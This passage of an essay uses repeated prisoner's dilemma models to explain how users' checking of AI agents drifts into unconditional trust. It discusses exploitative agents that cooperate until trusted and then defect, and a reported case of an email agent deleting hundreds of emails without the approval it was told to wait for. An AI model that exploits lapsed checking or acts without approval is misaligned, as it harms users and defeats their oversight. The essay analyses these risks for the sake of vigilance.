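# How conditional trust drifts into unconditional trust, and how exploitative AI agents can profit

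## Trust, checking and cooperation in repeated games

A conditional cooperator, human or artificial, cooperates only as long as its partner does, while an unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever its partner does. The two act identically while everyone behaves well, so conditional trust can turn into unconditional trust without anybody noticing. An exploitative agent can then easily exploit those who have stopped making their cooperation conditional. Evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when agents copy successful ones, gives a fairly exact account of how this happens. This matters in practice because people now hand much of their work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and checking that work takes time.

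Willison's blog records this change in one programmer. In October 2025, Willison (2025) began to suspect that a key skill with coding agents is knowing when not to review every line closely, an idea he called deeply uncomfortable. By May 2026, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviewed every line, even in software that other people would rely on, because the agent had kept being right. He likened this to depending on another team in a large company, whose code nobody reads until something breaks. But unlike a team, a coding agent has no reputation to lose. Each unsupervised success, he wrote, brings "a risk that I'll trust it at the wrong moment".

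Nothing had gone wrong for Willison when he wrote that, but something did for Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that Yue had tried out an email agent on a test inbox for weeks before using it on her real one. Her instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduced, was to suggest what to archive or delete and then wait for her approval. The real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's working text to make room, and the instruction was lost. The agent deleted hundreds of emails while Yue typed orders to stop. In a reply included in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explained that she had become overconfident because the setup had worked on the small inbox for so long. The lost instruction caused the deletions, and the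 agent was not exploiting anyone. But an exploitative agent would need a user to become less cautious after weeks of good results, as Yue did.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of such situations is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward. If both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

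*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) gives an example in which defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) gives the example of an online sales agent. The agent cooperates by recommending products that fit what the customer asked for, and defects by pushing more expensive ones or unnecessary warranties. The customer cooperates by continuing to use the agent, and defects by insisting on dealing with a human.

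Customers come back, though, and repetition changes the calculation. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, the continuation probability, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or ten when δ = 0.9. The uncertain ending matters because if both players knew which round was the last, they would defect in it, having no retaliation to fear. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the start. Modellers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.

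The argument relies mainly on three strategies. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. ALLC always cooperates and ALLD always defects. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) write such strategies as three numbers, which are the probabilities of cooperating in the first round, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. ALLD is (0, 0, 0), TFT is (1, 1, 0) and ALLC is (1, 1, 1). TFT and ALLC differ only in the last number, which has no effect until a partner defects.

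| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner who always cooperates | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| TFT against this partner | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| ALLC against this partner | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Partner who defects from round 4 | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| TFT against this partner | C | C | C | C | D | D |
| ALLC against this partner | C | C | C | C | C | C |

TFT and ALLC make the same moves throughout the upper half of the table, so an observer cannot tell them apart. In the lower half, their moves first differ in round 5, one round after the defection.

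With García and Traulsen's values and ten expected rounds, two TFT players earn 30 each. A lone ALLD player among them earns only 13, from 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. A lone defector earns less than the TFT players when R is greater than (1 − δ)T + δP, which with these values only requires δ to exceed one third. Against an ALLC player, the same defector earns 40 and the ALLC player earns nothing. In a population of TFT players, however, an ALLC player earns 30, the same as everyone else.

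### Copying, mutation and chance

Strategies spread in these models because agents copy them. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical rule. An agent with payoff f_A compares itself with another agent, whose payoff is f_B, and copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where β sets how much payoffs count. The probability is above one half when the other agent earns more and below one half when it earns less. Copying alone can't introduce a strategy that nobody uses, so the models also have agents occasionally try a strategy at random. This is called mutation, though "exploration" is perhaps a better word when the agents are people or software.

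When two strategies earn the same, the formula gives a copying probability of exactly one half, however large β is. The number of agents with each strategy then rises and falls by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. In a finite population, barring further mutation, every agent eventually has the same strategy. If all N agents earn the same, each is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everybody ends up with, so a single newcomer's strategy takes over with probability 1/N. Neither strategy has an advantage under drift, so in a population of 100, one ALLC player among 99 TFT players has the same 1 in 100 chance of taking over as one TFT player among 99 ALLC players.

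ALLD can't invade a population made up only of TFT players, but once ALLC has drifted to a high enough share, ALLD can invade and exploit the ALLC players. García and van Veelen call this route an indirect invasion. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) uses a separate term, neutral invasion, for the earlier step in which ALLC spreads among TFT players.

TFT and ALLC are neutral only while there are no defectors, no mistakes and no loss of payoff from checking. When defectors are present, TFT earns more than ALLC. Mistakes favour ALLC, because an accidental defection between two TFT players can start a long exchange of retaliation, whereas ALLC players never retaliate. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* therefore reports that ALLC has an actual advantage over TFT and invades it easily. García and Traulsen also discuss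 an earlier model in which ALLC can displace TFT because TFT's complexity slightly reduces its payoff. Exact equality between the two strategies is a useful starting point but probably rare in real life.

### Belief, cooperation and reduced checking

"Trust" can mean three things, and the meaning we choose determines whether it is right to say that ALLC trusts its partner and TFT doesn't.

In much of psychology and philosophy, trust is a state of mind, such as expecting a partner to behave well or being willing to be vulnerable to what the partner does. In experimental economics, it is usually a cooperative act. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, give the example of the investment game, in which one player hands money to another, who may or may not return some of it. The amount put at risk is the measure of trust. Trust can also mean reduced checking, where someone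 looks less often at what a partner has done and so saves time and effort.

Perret and colleagues object to the economists' measure because it equates cooperation with trust, which is only one of its causes. People may also cooperate because they are watching closely and are ready to retaliate. TFT facing a good partner cooperates in every round and, if checking is a separate act, also checks in every round. It therefore trusts completely by the economists' measure but not at all by the measure of reduced checking. ALLC is also an odd case, since it never checks and so has no checking to reduce. A strategy does trust in this sense if it checks every round until its partner has proved cooperative and then checks only occasionally. Han and colleagues set such a strategy, trust-based cooperation (TUC), against a deceiver that cooperates until it is trusted and then defects (TUD).

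Trust in the third sense can be measured by counting checks, which are observable actions, such as a player paying to see the partner's last move, a programmer opening the changed file, or an AI agent running a test on another agent's answer. Beliefs are harder to measure, because nobody can read them directly from a person's brain, and the internal state of a large language model is not much easier to interpret. An observer needs only a record of how often checks happen and how the rate changes as the partner builds up a good history. The same count works for humans and machines.

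A survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, provides decent evidence that asking people how much they trust a chatbot is a poor substitute for measuring how much they check it. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked them to rate statements about trusting a chatbot's answers and about double-checking before acting on them. About 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers, and 67% said that they double-check. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. When Pyae left out five people who had given the same rating to every statement, the correlation moved to −0.12, which is still too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size, though a weak link may exist. The survey also used a single statement for each idea and relied on self-reports. Because it took place at one moment, it can't show whether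 a given user's checking declines or holds steady over the months.

Counting checks also has a weakness, because the count doesn't show why a user stops checking. The agent may have earned the user's trust, or the result may no longer matter to the user. Loi and colleagues instead define the intensity of trust by both how much checking a person plans to do and how well the person expects the partner to perform. Their definition is closer to what people ordinarily mean by trust, but it brings back the belief about the partner that Perret and colleagues wanted to do without. The plain count is more practical for comparing people with machines, provided that researchers separately investigate why checking declines.

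### Why vigilance fades

Vigilance here means continuing to check a partner and being ready to respond to a defection. It can fade because it doesn't affect anyone's payoff, because it lowers the payoff of the player who checks, or because players become less attentive.

Biologists studying cavefish that have lost their eyes have faced a parallel question, which is whether a trait disappears because losing it makes no difference or because keeping it is a burden. Darwin attributed the loss to disuse. In the dark, mutations that damage the eye do no harm, so they can accumulate by chance. The rival explanation is that eyes take energy to build and maintain, so blind fish do better. Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, modelled a cave that sighted fish keep entering from the surface. They estimated that blindness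 had to carry an advantage of at least 0.5%, and perhaps as much as 50%, for the Mexican cavefish to go blind despite these arrivals. *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations* adds genetic evidence that genes tied to the lost traits show signs of selection in cave fish but not in surface fish. It also notes that distantly related cave animals have repeatedly lost the same traits, which is very unlikely to happen by chance alone.

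The same reasoning applies to checking. If vigilance fades by drift, it should fade slowly in large populations, follow different courses in different populations, and, until defectors arrive, recover about as readily as it declines. If it fades because checking is costly, it should decline in every population, and faster where checking costs more. Even a modest cost makes vigilance much easier to lose than to regain. Perret and colleagues mostly use a population of 100, β = 0.1, a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation and a checking cost of 0.25 per round. With those values, one ALLC player takes over a TFT population about 1 time in 37, while one TFT player takes over an ALLC population about 1 time in 440. Without the checking cost, both chances are 1 in 100.

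The effort of checking can also lead one person to stop, without a population in which people copy each other. Han and colleagues expect intelligent agents to be harder to check than people, because an agent's workings are hard to see and its makers may have designed it to hide things. A user who spends an hour on review week after week and finds nothing learns that the hour is badly spent. Willison's case looks like this. It can't be neutral drift, since reading code takes time and one programmer isn't a population. It doesn't look like tiredness either, since he knew he had stopped checking and could say why.

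People can also check less because their attention flags. Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean staying alert to rare signals, a narrower sense than game theorists might use, and they have known for more than 75 years that performance drops the longer a person keeps at it. The first demonstration used a simulated radar screen, and lifeguards and baggage screeners face the same problem. Researchers still don't agree on the cause. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the view that demanding tasks use up a limited mental resource, which fits the finding that performance declines more steeply on harder tasks. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) also describe theories in which control slips and the mind wanders, and others in which people keep weighing the task against better uses of their attention. Studies in which more motivation and interest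 slowed the decline support this last group. If these theories are right, some of what looks like tiredness is people judging that their attention is better used elsewhere, which makes flagging attention hard to distinguish from a choice to check less.

The distinction still matters because a person whose attention flags may keep checking. A reviewer can open and approve every file yet miss the error in each. A count of checks would show no change in trust. To detect this kind of decline, someone has to plant known errors and compare how many the reviewer catches at the start of a session and near the end.

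The remedies differ just as much. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) found that periodic feedback on performance eases the decline in attention, to a degree that depends on the person's cognitive ability. Such feedback should do little for a programmer who has decided that review takes too much time, but making review quicker might help. Quicker review doesn't help where checking already takes no effort and unconditional cooperation (ALLC) is spreading by chance. In that case, defections, real or staged, have to occur often enough that players who are ready to respond to them do better than those who always cooperate.

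## How always cooperating spreads among conditional cooperators and lets defectors in

A population of TFT players can include quite a lot of ALLC players before defection becomes advantageous. To work out how many, suppose that every player uses TFT, ALLC or ALLD, nobody makes mistakes, and checking doesn't reduce a player's payoff. The payoffs are those from García and Traulsen, R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, and the continuation probability is δ = 3/4, so a pair plays four rounds on average. The expected totals are as follows.

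| | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT earns | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| ALLC earns | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| ALLD earns | 7 | 16 | 4 |

An ALLD player gets 4 from a TFT player in the first round and 1 in each of the other three, for a total of 7. The TFT player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other three, for a total of 3. The rows for TFT and ALLC differ only in the last column.

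### The share at which a defector gains

Suppose one defector joins a large population in which a share x of the players use ALLC and the rest use TFT. The defector earns 16x + 7(1 − x) on average, or 7 + 9x, while nearly everyone else earns 12. The defector therefore earns more than they do once ALLC players make up more than five ninths of the population, or about 56%.

The same reasoning works for any payoffs. Against ALLC players alone, a defector earns T − R more per round than a cooperator does. Each TFT partner retaliates from the second round on, which brings the defector's average from that partner down by δ(T − P) per round. The defector breaks even when the two amounts balance, that is, when (1 − x)δ(T − P) = T − R. Solving for x gives the threshold:

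x* = 1 − (T − R)/(δ(T − P))

Longer relationships raise the threshold, because TFT players have more rounds in which to retaliate. With these payoffs it is about 33% when δ = 1/2, 56% when δ = 3/4 and 63% when δ = 0.9. But it can't go above (R − P)/(T − P), which here is two thirds, even if relationships never end. At that limit, a defector with two ALLC partners for every TFT partner averages (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3 per round, the same as a cooperator gets. So if fewer than a third of the players would retaliate, a defector gains however long relationships are expected to last. A larger temptation payoff means that more players have to be ready to retaliate. With T = 5, the value in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, at least half of them do.

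This is the simplest example of an indirect invasion. García and van Veelen report that when players can use any strategy, every equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded indirectly.

### How often drift gets that far

In a population of 100, everyone plays TFT except for one ALLC player. At each step, one randomly chosen player leaves and a copy of another takes its place. Both strategies earn 12, so the number of ALLC players is always as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, and its expected value stays at 1. If p is the chance that the number reaches 56, the first whole number above the threshold, before it falls to zero, then the expected number when it first reaches either value is 56p. This must still equal 1, so p is 1/56.

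Most ALLC newcomers therefore disappear without consequence. But ALLC's 1 in 56 chance of reaching 56 players is almost twice its 1 in 100 chance of taking over completely, so a population can become open to defectors without losing all its TFT players. When ALLC reaches 56 players, the process takes about 3,500 replacements on average, or 35 for each place in the population.

A larger population slows this drift but doesn't prevent it. Among 10,000 players, a single ALLC newcomer reaches the threshold only about 1 time in 5,600. But if each player is as likely as before to try something new, a population 100 times larger produces 100 times as many newcomers, so successful drifts begin about as often as before. Each one then takes 100 times as long, or about 3,500 replacements for each place in the population.

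Defectors spread much faster than unconditional cooperators do. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that when at least one of two competing strategies can resist any rare newcomer, the average time until one of them takes over grows in proportion to N ln N, where N is the number of players. The number of steps neutral drift takes grows with N². Increasing the population from 100 to 1,000 players therefore makes a contest between ALLC and ALLD about 15 times as long and the preceding drift about 100 times as long. An observer would see a long period in which everyone cooperates, then a fairly sudden shift to defection.

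Crossing the threshold also has no effect unless a defector appears while ALLC is above it. If none does, the 56 ALLC players have a 56% chance of growing to 100 and a 44% chance of dwindling back to zero. A lone defector that appears just after the crossing has only a tiny advantage, so it will usually disappear by chance.

### Which invasions end in collapse

An invasion harms ALLC players most. Against a defector, a TFT player loses once and then retaliates, earning 3 in all, while an ALLC player earns nothing. ALLC therefore shrinks faster than TFT as defectors multiply, and the defectors may eventually have only TFT players left to exploit.

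Whether TFT then recovers depends on how many TFT players remain. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* gives the rule for two strategies in a very large population. Let a and b be what TFT earns against itself and against ALLD, and let c and d be what ALLD earns against TFT and against itself. TFT grows if its share exceeds (d − b)/(a − b − c + d). In the example, a = 12, b = 3, c = 7 and d = 4, so TFT recovers if it makes up more than one sixth of the remaining TFT and ALLD players. Otherwise, ALLD takes over.

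In this game the outcome is predictable even before ALLC has gone. The usual equation for very large populations, the replicator equation, has each strategy grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. If t is the share of TFT and d is now the share of ALLD, TFT players earn 12 − 9d. Subtracting the average payoff of the whole population leaves d(6t − 1). This is positive whenever TFT has more than a sixth of the *whole* population, however the rest divides between ALLC and ALLD. (The split drops out because defecting gains exactly 1 here, whatever the partner does. With other payoffs it would matter too.)

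A rare defector can spread once ALLC's share of the population exceeds five ninths, but the invasion ends in collapse only if that share exceeds five sixths, leaving TFT with less than one sixth. Between the two thresholds, defectors spread for a while, remove many of the ALLC players they depend on, and then die out. Solving the equation for a few starting points gives the following outcomes.

| ALLC share when a rare defector arrives | Highest share ALLD reaches | Final population |
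|---|---|---|
| 50% | Does not spread | 50% TFT, 50% ALLC |
| 60% | 1.4% | 50% TFT, 50% ALLC |
| 75% | 38% | 82% TFT, 18% ALLC |
| 80% | 64% | 97% TFT, 3% ALLC |
| 90% | 100% | ALLD only |

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the 80% row, where TFT ends up with nearly the whole population even though defectors at one point make up almost two thirds of it. Those who live through the invasion suffer large losses, but the population comes out much more vigilant. At 90% the early stages would look much the same, but TFT never recovers.

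*A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* reports a similar course in a simulation on a grid, where each site adopts the strategy of its highest-scoring neighbour. The grid started with a random mixture of ALLC, ALLD, TFT and a strategy that chooses its moves at random. Without mistakes, ALLD spread very briefly and then TFT predominated. TFT was common from the start, so the simulation did not test what happens after a long drift towards ALLC.

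Long relationships help much more here than at the first threshold. In this game, TFT needs a share above (1 − δ)/(2δ) to recover, which is one sixth at δ = 3/4 but only one eighteenth at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.9, ALLC would therefore have to exceed 94% before an invasion ended in collapse. With endless relationships, the required share falls to zero. Likewise, in the infinite-population model in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, defectors nearly always die out and leave some mixture of TFT and ALLC when repetition is endless, there is no mutation, and playing TFT has no cost.

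However, the same paper finds that ALLD eventually takes over if TFT carries even a small cost and there is still no mutation. This is probably because defectors become extremely rare while TFT is common, and the cost keeps pushing the population from TFT towards ALLC in the meantime. By the time defectors are numerous enough to matter, hardly any TFT players remain to retaliate. A defector that arrives earlier, when ALLC is at 60% or 75%, sets off a correction because enough players still retaliate.

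In a population of 100, these thresholds are only a guide. A sixth of the population is about 17 TFT players, few enough that chance could eliminate them. When one ALLC player enters, the chance that drift alone brings TFT below that number is about 1 in 84.

### How defection gives way to TFT again

Cooperation can also recover after a collapse. A lone TFT player among defectors earns 3 from each of them while they earn 4 from each other, so TFT starts at a disadvantage, but two TFT players earn 12 from each other. In a population of 100, TFT does better than ALLD once more than 18 players use it. In a finite population, TFT occasionally spreads from a single player past this threshold by chance, which never happens in an infinitely large population that follows the replicator equation.

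Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied the whole process in finite populations of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players. Players mostly adopted strategies that did well, but occasionally mutated to a different one. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that each strategy could mutate into either of the other two with equal probability, and that TFT carried a complexity cost. The cost represents the effort of interpreting the partner's last move, which ALLC and ALLD players can ignore.

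Of the three strategies, only ALLD is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that when everyone plays it, a single player who switches to another strategy does worse. A player who switches to ALLC when everyone plays TFT loses nothing, and even gains once the complexity cost is counted. Classical theory, which deals with infinitely large populations, therefore predicts that ALLD will win. Imhof and colleagues instead observed populations that cycled repeatedly from ALLD to TFT, then to ALLC, and back to ALLD. More surprisingly, the average over time could consist entirely of TFT. They also found that in infinitely large populations with mutation, the shares of the three strategies settle into a stable cycle for certain combinations of cost and mutation rate.

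The two findings are compatible because the order of the stages doesn't determine how long each one lasts. Every turn of the cycle passes through defection, but a population spends most of its time in the states that are hard to leave. If ALLD gives way to TFT quickly while TFT gives way to ALLC slowly, TFT predominates.

It is possible to calculate how long each stage lasts. Fudenberg and Imhof (2004), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, deal with the case in which mutations are so rare that one newcomer either takes over or disappears before the next arrives. The population then spends almost all its time with everybody using the same strategy, and the long-run shares follow from the chance that a newcomer takes over in each case. Under the copying rule of Perret and colleagues, that chance is

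1/(1 + e^(−βG₁) + e^(−βG₂) + … + e^(−βG_{N−1}))

where G_k is the sum of the newcomer's payoff advantages when 1, 2, and so on up to k players use its strategy, and β is again how much payoffs count. When payoffs are equal, this reduces to the 1/N of neutral drift.

In the worked example, with 100 players, β = 0.1 and payoffs averaged per round, a single ALLC player takes over a TFT population 1 time in 100. A single ALLD player takes over an ALLC population about 1 time in 10, and a single TFT player takes over an ALLD population about 1 time in 62. The population therefore leaves ALLC quickly, ALLD more slowly and TFT most slowly. In the long run it spends 60% of its time at TFT, 34% at ALLD and 6% at ALLC. ALLC makes the population vulnerable to defectors even though it is rarely in the majority.

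### Population size, strength of selection and cost

The same calculation shows that the balance shifts easily. Each row below changes only the item in its label, and the figures are long-run shares of time.

| Conditions | TFT | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 players, four rounds on average, β = 0.1, no cost | 60% | 6% | 34% |
| Endless relationships | 74% | 7% | 19% |
| 1,000 players | 38% | under 1% | 62% |
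| 1,000 players and endless relationships | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Selection ten times as strong (β = 1) | 33% | 1% | 66% |
| TFT pays 0.25 per round | 20% | 5% | 75% |

A larger population can help either TFT or ALLD, depending on how long relationships last. When they last four rounds on average, TFT does better than ALLD only if it has more than 18 players out of 100, or more than 168 out of 1,000, and chance alone seldom produces the larger number. When relationships are endless, the first round no longer counts, so a lone TFT player earns as much as the defectors, and two TFT players earn more. TFT's chance of replacing ALLD is then inversely proportional to the square root of the population size, while ALLC's chance of replacing TFT is inversely proportional to the population size itself. As the population grows, TFT's share of the time approaches 100%, although the population never stops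 cycling between strategies.

*Evolutionary game dynamics with three strategies in finite populations* also finds that a single TFT player is more likely to take over the population than a single ALLC or ALLD player when the number of rounds is intermediate and the payoffs meet a further condition.

Stronger selection doesn't change the drift from TFT to ALLC, but it makes ALLD spread faster among ALLC players and makes the barrier to TFT's return harder to cross. Both effects lengthen the time spent in defection. A deduction from TFT's payoff makes ALLC replace TFT faster and also makes it harder for TFT to return once ALLD has taken over. In the table, a deduction of one twelfth of the payoff from mutual cooperation reduces TFT from 60% of the time to 20%. With any fixed deduction, however small, a large enough population with very rare mutations spends almost all its time at ALLD.

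These percentages are probably too pessimistic about TFT because they are calculated for extremely rare mutations. When mutations are that rare, no defector arrives while ALLC is only partway through its spread, so the calculation leaves out every invasion that would have corrected itself. The outcome therefore also depends on how often players experiment.

Mistakes can reverse the result. In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) returned to the three strategies, but made relationships endless and had players occasionally make the wrong move. Two TFT players then retaliate so often that each of the four possible outcomes occurs equally often. With the payoffs in the worked example, each would average 2 per round instead of 3, while ALLC players lose hardly anything. A lone TFT player also does slightly worse than the defectors around it.

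In their proof, the chance that a single TFT or ALLC player replaces ALLD shrinks exponentially as the population grows. The chances that ALLC replaces TFT and that ALLD then replaces ALLC both stay above some fixed value. With rare mutations, a large population therefore spends practically all its time at ALLD in the long run. This is the opposite of the 2005 finding for the same three strategies.

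In smaller populations the effect is less extreme. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports a cycle among 100 players who sometimes make mistakes and who can also use a fourth strategy, doing the opposite of what their partner last did. A single TFT player took over from ALLD 1.3% of the time, slightly more often than expected from neutral drift, and the population spent 61.9% of its time at ALLD. The paper's explanation is that leaving ALLD takes more newcomers than the other steps in the cycle. One ALLC player has an advantage among TFT players, and so does one ALLD player among ALLC players, but it takes two TFT players to gain an advantage over ALLD.

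In the 2007 paper, Imhof and colleagues also tested a large population with only TFT and ALLD, under the same mistakes and rare mutations. They found that TFT wins completely as long as the benefit of cooperating exceeds its cost. When they added ALLC, ALLD won instead, even though almost none of the population played ALLC in the long run.

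## Larger strategy sets, mistakes and experimentation in simulations

The models that cycle from TFT to ALLC to ALLD and back include only a few strategies, but game theorists have proved that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, no conditional strategy can keep harmless-looking newcomers from spreading. This holds even for strategies that, like real players, can count defections, forgive some of them or insist on a trial period.

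### Why no strategy is safe

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if every rare newcomer earns strictly less than the players already there. Either the newcomer does worse against the existing strategy than that strategy does against itself, or the two tie there and the newcomer does worse against its own kind than the existing strategy does against the newcomer. Neutral stability is a weaker condition that also allows newcomers that earn exactly as much. A neutrally stable strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no series of neutral newcomers can make it possible for another newcomer to earn more. García and van Veelen list which of these conditions any strategy can meet when relationships last long enough.

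| Condition | What it rules out | Strategies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | A single player gains by switching | Infinitely many |
| Neutral stability | A rare newcomer earns more | Infinitely many, including TFT |
| Robustness against indirect invasions | Neutral newcomers open the way for one that earns more | None |
| Evolutionary stability | A rare newcomer earns as much or more | None |

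TFT fails the last condition because ALLC ties with it, and fails the third because ALLC lets ALLD invade. *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), an earlier paper by García and van Veelen, proves that every equilibrium can be invaded indirectly in a similar way.

The idea of the proof is fairly simple for a strategy whose players always cooperate with each other. Such a strategy must punish defection, or ALLD would exploit it, but the punishment never happens while everyone cooperates. A mutant that responds to defection exactly as the original strategy responds to cooperation therefore makes the same moves as everyone else, earns the same, and can spread by drift. Because these mutants never punish, a defector can exploit a population of them in every round. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) uses this construction for strategies of any finite complexity. It turns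 TFT into ALLC, and it turns a strategy with a long memory and graduated penalties into one that looks just as elaborate but never imposes a penalty.

García and van Veelen conclude that intelligence offers little protection, since their argument applies no matter how sophisticated the strategies are. They expect the level of cooperation to depend more on which new strategies players try and how often.

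Drift also leads populations out of defection. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner, is neutral among ALLD players because it never meets cooperation and so always defects. Once it is common, a player who cooperates twice before starting to copy can do well. Suspicious tit-for-tat copies the first cooperative move in the second round, while the other player is still cooperating, and the pair then cooperates for good. With the payoffs of the worked example, this newcomer earns more than the defectors once suspicious tit-for-tat exceeds about 26% of the population. ALLC had to reach about 56% before ALLD could spread, so the drift out of defection is shorter. However, the right kind of cooperator also has to appear while suspicious tit-for-tat is common.

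ALLD was the only strict equilibrium when there were just three strategies, so it looked safer than TFT, but it loses that advantage in the larger set.

### Simulations without a limit on complexity

García and van Veelen describe simulations with no limit on how complex strategies can become. Each player follows a finite automaton, which is a list of states. Each state specifies a move and which state comes next after either move by the partner. ALLC needs one state and TFT needs two. Runs typically begin with ALLD only. In each generation, the program pairs players at random for a repeated game of uncertain length, with the payoffs and continuation probability of the worked example. It then draws each member of the next generation from the current one, with probability proportional to payoff. A player mutates with a small probability (1 in 10,000 in the runs they show) by gaining or losing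 a state, changing the move in a state, or redirecting a link between states.

A mutation can turn TFT into ALLC by redirecting one link, so that TFT's cooperative state leads back to itself after a defection. By contrast, a one-state ALLC player needs a second state and the right links before it can retaliate. Mutations of this kind are therefore probably more likely to remove retaliation than to create it.

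New mutants appear constantly, so the researchers needed a rule for when a population has left an equilibrium. They recorded the most common strategies, taking only as many as needed to make up at least 90% of the population. For example, a population with 65% of strategy A, 30% of B and 5% of C counts as a mixture of A and B. With a threshold close to 100%, every short-lived mutant would count as a departure, while a threshold of 50% would hide all mixtures.

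For each recorded change, they calculated whether the mutant earned more than, less than or the same as the existing players. They counted a path as an indirect invasion if it started at an equilibrium, passed through at least one neutral mutant and ended with a mutant that had an advantage. In the remaining cases, a mutant with a disadvantage had spread by chance.

Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of transitions in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. This is strong evidence that the neutral step matters outside the three-strategy model. But the percentages cover transitions in both directions, so we can't tell from them what share of collapses began with a loss of vigilance.

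A small penalty for complexity changes the theory more than the simulations. Van Veelen and García reduced players' payoffs for each state their strategy used. ALLD then becomes evolutionarily stable, because suspicious tit-for-tat is penalized for a second state that gains it nothing among defectors. But when the penalty is tiny, almost neutral mutants still drift much as neutral ones do. In the simulations, average cooperation rose steadily as the penalty fell, and approached the level without any penalty. With endless relationships, a penalty of 0.1 per state brought cooperation close to zero, compared with a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation.

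### What mistakes change

Mistakes turn the tie between TFT and ALLC into a large advantage for ALLC. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* assumes that players make the wrong move 1% of the time and that relationships are endless. Under those assumptions and the worked example's payoffs, a single ALLC player among TFT players averages about 2.95 per round, while the TFT players average only 2 with each other. When the ALLC player defects by mistake, its TFT partner defects once in return, and the defections stop there because the ALLC player doesn't retaliate.

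ALLC therefore earns almost 50% more than everyone around it and keeps an advantage until it makes up about 99% of the population, so the change from TFT to ALLC is no longer drift. Past that point, the few remaining TFT players earn slightly more because their retaliation against ALLC players goes unanswered.

Conditional cooperators can avoid most of this loss by forgiving. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. If one of two GTFT players defects by mistake, each defection provokes another with probability 1 − q, so the mistake leads to (1 − q)/q more defections on average. This is nine when q is 0.1 and two when q is 1/3.

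The limit on forgiveness is easiest to see in the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a benefit b. Cooperating with a GTFT player, instead of defecting, raises the chance that it cooperates in the next round by 1 − q. That increase is worth b(1 − q), which exceeds c as long as q is below 1 − c/b. If c is 70% of b, a GTFT player can forgive up to 30% of defections before its partners do better by defecting.

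Forgiveness solves the problem of mistakes but makes drift important again. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies*, GTFT-like players resist ALLD until strategies resembling ALLC have drifted to a high share. Without mistakes, GTFT players with different levels of tolerance, q, all earn the same against each other. Tolerance can therefore rise from 10% to 20% to 40% without lowering anyone's payoff, and no single increase looks like a switch to unconditional cooperation.

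One strategy in the same paper does keep ALLC out. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned T or R, and otherwise changes it. When it defects by accident against an ALLC player, it earns T, so it keeps defecting. ALLC players therefore do badly among such partners and can't spread by drift. In effect, win-stay, lose-shift players stay conditional because they can exploit unconditional cooperators. Mistakes make this possible because they bring every instruction in a strategy into use, so a mutant can no longer drop one without affecting its payoff.

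This protection depends on the cost of cooperation. The paper compared all 16 strategies that respond with certainty to both players' last moves. When the cost was low, the population spent 26.0% of its time at win-stay, lose-shift and 10.9% at ALLD. When it was high, the figures were 7.8% and 26.6%. ALLD overtakes win-stay, lose-shift when the cost approaches half the benefit, because a win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates again after mutual defection, which lets ALLD exploit it every second round.

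### What experimentation changes

Drift towards ALLC needs long periods without defectors. Players who try strategies at random shorten those periods, because some of them try defection.

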